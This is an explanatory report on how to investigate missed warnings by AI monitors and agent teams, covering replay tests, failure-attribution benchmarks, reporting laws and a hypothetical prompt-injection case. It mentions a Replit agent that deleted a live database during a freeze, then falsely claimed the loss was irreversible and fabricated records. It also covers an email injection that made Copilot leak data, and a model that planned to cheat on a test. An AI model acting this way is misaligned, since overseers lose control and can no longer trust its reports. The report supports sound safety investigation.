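|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2% | Training examples and tests, because the detector is blind to this input |
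| 60 | 24–37% | The threshold, and the decision to rely on a single run |
| 198 | 96–100% | The night itself, because the detector may have received a different input or never run |

A flag leads to a warning only if a human reviewer escalates it. If reviewers would have escalated half of the flags, the chance that another run would have led to an escalation is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, with an interval of about 12 to 18%. That interval leaves out any uncertainty about the escalation rate. If the rate comes from a trial in which 10 of 20 reviewers escalated the flag, the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70%, and the chance of an escalation could be anywhere from 7 to 26%.

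None of this shows what caused the miss, because the investigator has not yet changed anything. Suppose the detector saw only the user's latest message. When the investigator adds the earlier ones, it flags 180 of 200 runs, or 90%. The missing history made a large difference to the detector, but with the same reviewers, the chance of an escalation rises only from 15% to 45%, still less than "more likely than not". An investigator who examined only the detector would recommend giving it the history and leave unchanged a review stage that discards half of the true flags.

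Another change to test is running the detector five times on each message and flagging the message if any run flags it. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. False alarms would increase too. A harmless message with a 1% chance of being flagged on each run would have almost a 5% chance over five runs.

*CARE* applies this method to a working service. It varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately, and labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when no single change isolates the cause. This label helps because a company that wrongly blames the model may train it to work around a broken tool. Du and Chen add that replay can be exact only on a system that the investigator fully controls and that runs one request at a time. On a hosted model, the investigator gets only statistical evidence and should report how closely the reruns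 followed the original.

Replay can also test a detector's stated reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI model whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on a programming test, but they also cite evidence that penalizing a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. If a detector wrote that it passed over a threat because the message looked like fiction, the investigator can remove the signs of fiction and run the detector again. If the flag rate hardly changes, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

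All of these tests hold the input fixed. But if the monitored system can act to avoid detection, it may have shaped that input, so a failure to warn is weaker evidence that the detector was at fault.

### Detectors that miss the same things

Companies seldom rely on one detector. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which fast filters screen every message, slower classifiers examine the ones the filters flag, and other software periodically reviews the logs. The slower classifiers never see a message that the filters let through, so only the log review can catch what the filters miss.

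A backup detector helps only with threats that the first detector misses and the backup catches. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of threats. If their misses are independent, 1% of threats get past both. If they learned from the same examples, the second might miss 70% of the threats that the first misses, and then 7% get past both. An investigator can check for this overlap by running both detectors on a sample of similar threats and comparing the share that both miss with the share expected if their misses were independent.

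*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rerunning one model is a weaker check than asking a different one. In the study, language models looked for mistakes in the logs of other AI systems. Repeated runs of one model disagreed with each other much less than different models did, and mixtures of models from different developers matched human experts best. Finding mistakes in logs differs from detecting threats, but the same weakness would undermine the five-run remedy, because five more runs will not help if a detector has flagged an input in none of 200.

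Shared training also changes the causal verdict when two detectors miss the same threat. If either detector could have raised the warning alone, repairing either one would have been enough. But if both had to detect the threat, the miss is overdetermined, and neither detector passes the but-for test because repairing it alone would not have prevented the miss. The shared training examples may pass the test, since correcting them could have repaired both detectors at once. An investigator who examines only the detectors could therefore overlook the training examples as a cause.

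### Incidents that people noticed first

Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Automatic monitors raised the rest. False alarms made up 11.0% of the monitor-raised incidents in the AI services and 3.8% in the others.

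The AI services seem to have had both more misses and more false alarms. A different threshold alone would not explain both, so the evidence available to their monitors was probably poorer. The figures don't prove this, because a person may report an incident that a monitor would have caught a minute later, and the share of alarms that are false also depends on how often incidents occur.

One reason is that an ordinary program often stops with an error message when it fails, while a language model can return a fluent, useless answer that the server records as a success, and only the user can tell. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other services, and that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since then.

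An investigator should look for users' complaints as well as alarms. At Anthropic in 2025, users complained about Claude weeks before the company opened an investigation.

### Which agent made the mistake?

Attribution becomes harder when several AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, pass work to each other. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could read the log of a failed task and identify the agent and step responsible. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the 184 failures in their benchmark, Who&When. They marked the "decisive error" in each, using a but-for test: a mistake qualified if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and if several qualified, the earliest was chosen. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and found the exact step in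 14.2%.

Accuracy has improved a lot since. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reached 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 52.7% in identifying the step. Their software first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how each suspicious step affected the result. In one log, an agent fetched a table of films, a second agent overlooked one while comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five instead of six. The software correctly attributed the error to the second agent. Long logs from elaborate systems remain difficult. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found the exact step in 50.0% of failures from automatically designed teams of agents but only 32.8% of those from a hand-built team.

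Deng and colleagues scored 85.4% and 80.3% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but its failures seem easier to diagnose than those in the original. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the creators of Who&When Pro made its failures by inserting one error into a successful run. This makes the labels unusually reliable, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. In Deng and colleagues' own tests, a model that was simply given the whole log found the right step in 69.7% of the Pro failures and 17.9% of the original ones.

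Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that a model can score well without diagnosing the failure. In one group of Pro logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning gave the right answer 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those logs scored almost perfectly, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so the flaw matters most for models trained on the benchmark.

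The human labels are also open to dispute. When In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to a failure, all three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that any of them marked. Experts agree more when they name a single decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement on one set of tasks and somewhat less on longer programming tasks. But a single-step label leaves out failures to act. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role suggested a duty to check or coordinate the work stayed silent through the decisive error, and the annotators blamed another agent.

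Diagnostic software can explain an error convincingly and still get its cause wrong. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), the best system scored 84.9 out of 100 for how well the evidence supported its accounts of how an error had spread, but only 2.9 for the causal links it named. Most of this software also judges a correction's effect without making the correction and rerunning the task. Investigators can use it to decide which steps to replay first, but they still need to replay them.

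### When no agent checks the whole

Sometimes each agent does its assigned work and the team still misses the danger. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight programmers.

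With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

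Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else in the group. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data or to fix a danger they had noticed. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

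This evidence has two weaknesses. The model used to search the logs for these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which creates a risk of hindsight bias, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The tests of remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the team and measured the result. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task and closed most of the gap for most models on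 the news task.

An investigator of such a miss might find that every agent did its assigned work. Developers often want agents to stay within their assignments, since an agent that takes on other work uninvited can do damage. The decision to divide the work without making anyone responsible for the result is a better candidate for a cause. The army's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the night before October 7, when no single authority saw all the intelligence.

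With a team of AI agents, though, the investigator can test the conclusion. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most arrangements about 30 times. If the team has been preserved, the investigator could add a safety lead, repeat the task and count how often the warning got through.

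## How should a missed warning involving advanced AI be investigated?

Investigators can rerun an AI system only if somebody has preserved it and will let them use it. There may often be no outside investigator. A security practitioner who collects methods and case files on the website AI Investigations had found no published formal investigation of any of the site's three incidents by June 2026. In one, from July 2025, a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible, and fabricated records. Three cases are too few to show what is typical, and the companies may have investigated privately. The practitioner also writes that the field has no established method and no shared standard of evidence, and the research literature largely supports this.

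### Frameworks for finding causes

For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues propose sorting possible causes into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code connecting a model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. The label "cognitive" refers to observable mistakes and does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

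Each group needs different records. The examples here apply the framework to an AI monitor that missed a threat:

| Group | Possible cause of the miss | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System | The training data had no threats in French | Training documents, change logs, standing instructions |
| Contextual | A tool cut off the earlier messages | User's messages, tool versions, error logs |
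| Cognitive | The monitor took the threat for fiction | The model's written reasoning, outputs and actions |

Without these records, outsiders can't fully investigate failures such as EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot misidentified the instructions as the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also can't check whether the fix was adequate.

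The framework produces hypotheses that an investigator still has to test. It also focuses on the agent, so for a warning chain it must be extended to cover the people who review the agent's alerts and the organization that employs them.

### Getting the reports in

An investigator also has to hear about the incident. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that a designer has to make:

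- whether the aim is learning or accountability;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether to cover safety, security or violations of rights;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with a report.

The first choice, whether a reporting system is meant for learning from failures or for holding people accountable, constrains most of the others. Fear of punishment discourages reports, so one system rarely serves both aims. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

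They also make a strong case for collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Near misses are especially useful for studying warnings, because a warning system can fail many times before anyone gets hurt, as Metro's track circuits did.

In a July 2026 survey of the field, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Existing report forms also treat causes differently. On the European Commission's template, reporters answer "What is the likely cause?" and leave firm answers to later reports. On the form from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, they say at the outset whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that reporters mark each answer as known,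 estimated or unknown, which would help stop a company's first guess from becoming the official explanation.

### Should AI have its own NTSB?

In a 2024 report for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase argued for an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Chatzipanagiotis for independent investigation authorities in the EU and a separation between reporting and liability. It adds that operators tend to suppress incident reports, or regulators tend to politicize them, unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate institutions.

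The Guam crash supports keeping investigators separate from regulators, because the FAA's own account left out the NTSB's criticism of FAA management. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they review their own decisions.

Wei and Heim give several reasons to doubt that aviation is a good model for AI, though they don't oppose a board. The confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when US railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard and guard their technical data, and their staff have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. Harm from general-purpose AI also crosses many industries. An agency that works closely with the companies may also end up serving their interests.

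The railway example is an argument against relying on volunteers, but a board with legal power to demand records wouldn't need them. The other objections are harder to answer. The NTSB's party system also works partly because the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union have different interests and can correct each other. An AI company may have built the model, the monitor and the product, and employ the reviewer too. In that case no other party would know the system well enough to contradict the company.

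People also disagree about how much power an investigator should have. The NTSB can only recommend changes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that could demand the information it needs and then compel AI companies to improve their security. Such an agency would get more problems fixed, but companies would have more reason to hide evidence from it.

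In the European Union, the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act. The office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines.

Insurers could prompt investigations without waiting for a new law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. However, insurers mainly want to know who has to pay, and they might not publish what they find.

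A small board that chooses a few severe incidents and near misses to investigate each year seems the best of these options for explaining why a warning failed. Notification would have to be compulsory, because the board couldn't choose incidents it didn't know about.

### What the law requires

None of the three main reporting laws creates such a board. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

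- somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

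New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment, education or essential services. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

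| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | In practice, probably December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | – | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Near misses | Only dangerous deception by a model | Only dangerous deception by a model | No |
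| Method for finding causes | None | None | None, but the provider must investigate |

The New York dates and deadline come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's reporting duty, *Article 73*, was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus has postponed the rules for those systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The reporting duty will probably have little effect before then.

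None of these definitions includes a failure to warn. A miss is reportable only if the harm that follows fits the definition. If a monitor misses ten dangerous messages and nobody gets hurt, the company normally has nothing to report. The exception in SB 53 and the RAISE Act matters for advanced AI, though, because a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring may cause a warning to fail.

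The laws also do little to establish causes. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists four items for a New York report, none of which is the cause of the incident: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings.

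A separate EU code of practice covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to report the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues examined a draft in 2025, the EU had not explained how to do such an analysis or what evidence to use.

### A procedure in nine steps

The following procedure combines steps that have each been used in some field, named in brackets, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on an AI incident.

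1. *Preserve the system and its records* (accident investigation and digital forensics). Investigators save the model version, its settings, the logs and the whole alert queue, including the harmless alerts.
2. *Record what each link received and passed on* (systems engineering and software postmortems). Each entry has a time and is marked as known, estimated or unknown.
3. *Test each link separately* (engineering failure analysis). The NTSB did this at Fort Totten by laying a wire across the rails. For an AI monitor, investigators can use a set of known threats and harmless cases.
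4. *Replay the incident with one change at a time* (controlled experiments and flight simulation). If no single change produces the warning, investigators try pairs, because the miss may be overdetermined.
5. *Re-review the alerts without revealing the outcome* (psychology). This shows whether trained colleagues would have made the same decision.
6. *Trace thresholds and staffing to the people who set them* (research on organizational accidents). The finding should name the decision, what those people knew and what else they could have done.
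7. *State how confident each causal finding is* (intelligence analysis). One report can be sure about the monitor and unsure about the managers.
8. *Keep safety findings apart from liability* (aviation). A different body decides on punishment and compensation.
9. *Track the recommendations* (safety boards and software postmortems). Somebody has to check that each repair works. The NTSB had closed its Kansas City recommendation as resolved more than three years before the Guam crash.

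The first two steps require little effort and can't be delayed, so companies should do them after every serious miss or near miss. The others can take weeks and may be worth doing in only a few cases.

Stopping the damage can conflict with preserving the evidence, because shutting down an agent may erase its working state. AI Investigations recommends revoking the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only if those steps fail. If people are in danger, stopping the agent matters more than keeping a complete record.

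CAST, Leveson's procedure for analyzing accidents, has a companion called STPA for finding hazards in advance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that a company that has already used STPA can reuse the diagrams from that analysis to start a CAST investigation quickly.

Investigators can ask an AI model why it failed, which they can't do with a track circuit. AI Investigations advises treating the model's answers as artifacts to examine, not as testimony. The Replit agent's false claim about the database it deleted is a good reason for this caution. Investigators should also find out whether an agent could write to its own logs.

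### Three chances to stop a release

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that answers customers' email. During a trial, an email with hidden instructions makes the agent try to send a customer's bank details to a stranger. The trial software blocks the message. An AI monitor issues a low-priority alert, and a reviewer closes it as a quirk of the trial. The release committee sees only alerts that reviewers have escalated, so it approves the launch. A month later, the same trick exposes the details of 4,000 customers.

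The investigators preserve the monitor and the queue of 400 alerts. The reviewer had two eight-hour days to check them, about 2.4 minutes per alert. The timeline shows that the monitor received a shortened copy of the email that left out the hidden instructions.

The unchanged monitor rates the event as high priority in 20 of 200 reruns. When it receives the whole email, it does so in 170. The investigators then mix the alert with others from the queue and give them to 20 trained reviewers, who have 2.4 minutes for each and don't know which one mattered. Two of the ten reviewers who see the alert marked low priority escalate it, compared with seven of the ten who see it marked high priority.

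Company records show that the committee delayed four of the ten earlier releases for which it received an escalated alert. With nothing changed, the chance of an escalation is

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25,

and the chance of a delay is 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. The same calculation gives the effect of each change:

| Change | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The monitor receives the whole email | 25% |
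| The reviewer escalates every alert | 40% |
| The committee delays after any escalation | 25% |
| The monitor receives the whole email, and the committee delays after any escalation | 63% |

Changing the reviewer's behaviour has the largest effect of any single change, but it would mean escalating all 400 alerts, which would make the review pointless. A hasty inquiry might look only at the size of that effect and blame the reviewer, even though eight out of ten colleagues would also have closed this alert as it appeared on the screen. Changing both the monitor and the committee's rule is more practical, and it is the only option in the table that makes a delay more likely than not.

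Next, the investigators find out who made the relevant decisions. An engineering manager had shortened the emails to save money, although earlier tests had shown that the monitor missed more attacks when emails were shortened. The head of product had assigned one reviewer for two days. The committee had written its own rules, which let it approve a release without resolving an escalated alert.

The investigators can be highly confident that the shortened email lowered the monitor's rating. They can be moderately confident about the reviewers, since the difference between two and seven out of ten comes from a small trial. They have much less evidence about the committee. Four delays in ten cases are compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 69%. If the true rate is at the top of that range, an escalation alone would probably have stopped the release.

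The safety report recommends giving the monitor whole emails and requiring the committee to resolve every escalated alert before a launch. A court can decide separately what the company owes its customers. Six months later, the investigators test the repaired monitor on new attacks as well as the original one, because the company may have trained it to recognize the original email.

The blocked message during the trial was the best opportunity to learn about the problem. It was also a near miss, and none of the three laws would have required the company to report it.

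### Obstacles

Investigators would have trouble getting the information this procedure needs, because a company may regard its model, its training methods and even its alert threshold as trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access on the company's premises or through a special connection, with technical support. As an example of such cooperation, they cite the UK and US government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. A board could also publish test results without publishing the code. But it would need the power to overrule secrecy claims, since a company could otherwise use them to hide embarrassing decisions.

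Users' privacy is harder to protect because the logs may contain intimate conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names isn't always enough, since attackers can sometimes work out whose data it is. Many companies therefore delete logs quickly, and some have contracts with business customers under which they store nothing by default.

Deletion rules can make a miss especially hard to investigate. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Under such a rule, records of threats the detector missed are deleted much sooner than records of those it caught. If the harm comes eight months after the conversation, as in Tumbler Ridge, the log of an undetected threat may be gone long before anyone looks for it.

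As a partial remedy, the company could keep a small random sample of unflagged conversations for longer, under strict access rules. The sample would probably not contain the conversation under investigation, but it would help investigators estimate how often the detector misses similar threats. The company should tell users about the sampling, because it would mean storing some innocent people's conversations for longer.

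Legal exposure gives companies a reason not to investigate thoroughly or write down what they find. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms intentionally document less when they expect the records to appear in a lawsuit. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.

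A law could keep the investigating board's conclusions, and the statements witnesses make to it, out of court while leaving the original logs available as evidence. Engineers could then explain their mistakes more freely, and victims would still have the evidence they need. If the protection also covered the logs, companies could use a safety investigation to keep evidence from the people they had harmed.

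Finally, there are few independent experts. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical skill to analyze these incidents. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Many of the people who understand these systems best have probably worked for one of those companies or might want to.

A board could borrow engineers from the company under investigation, as the NTSB does, but it should recruit others from competitors, universities and government institutes to check their work. It could also use AI models to search logs and run replays. Using models from several developers would be safer, because a model from the company under investigation may fail in the same ways as the monitor that missed the threat.
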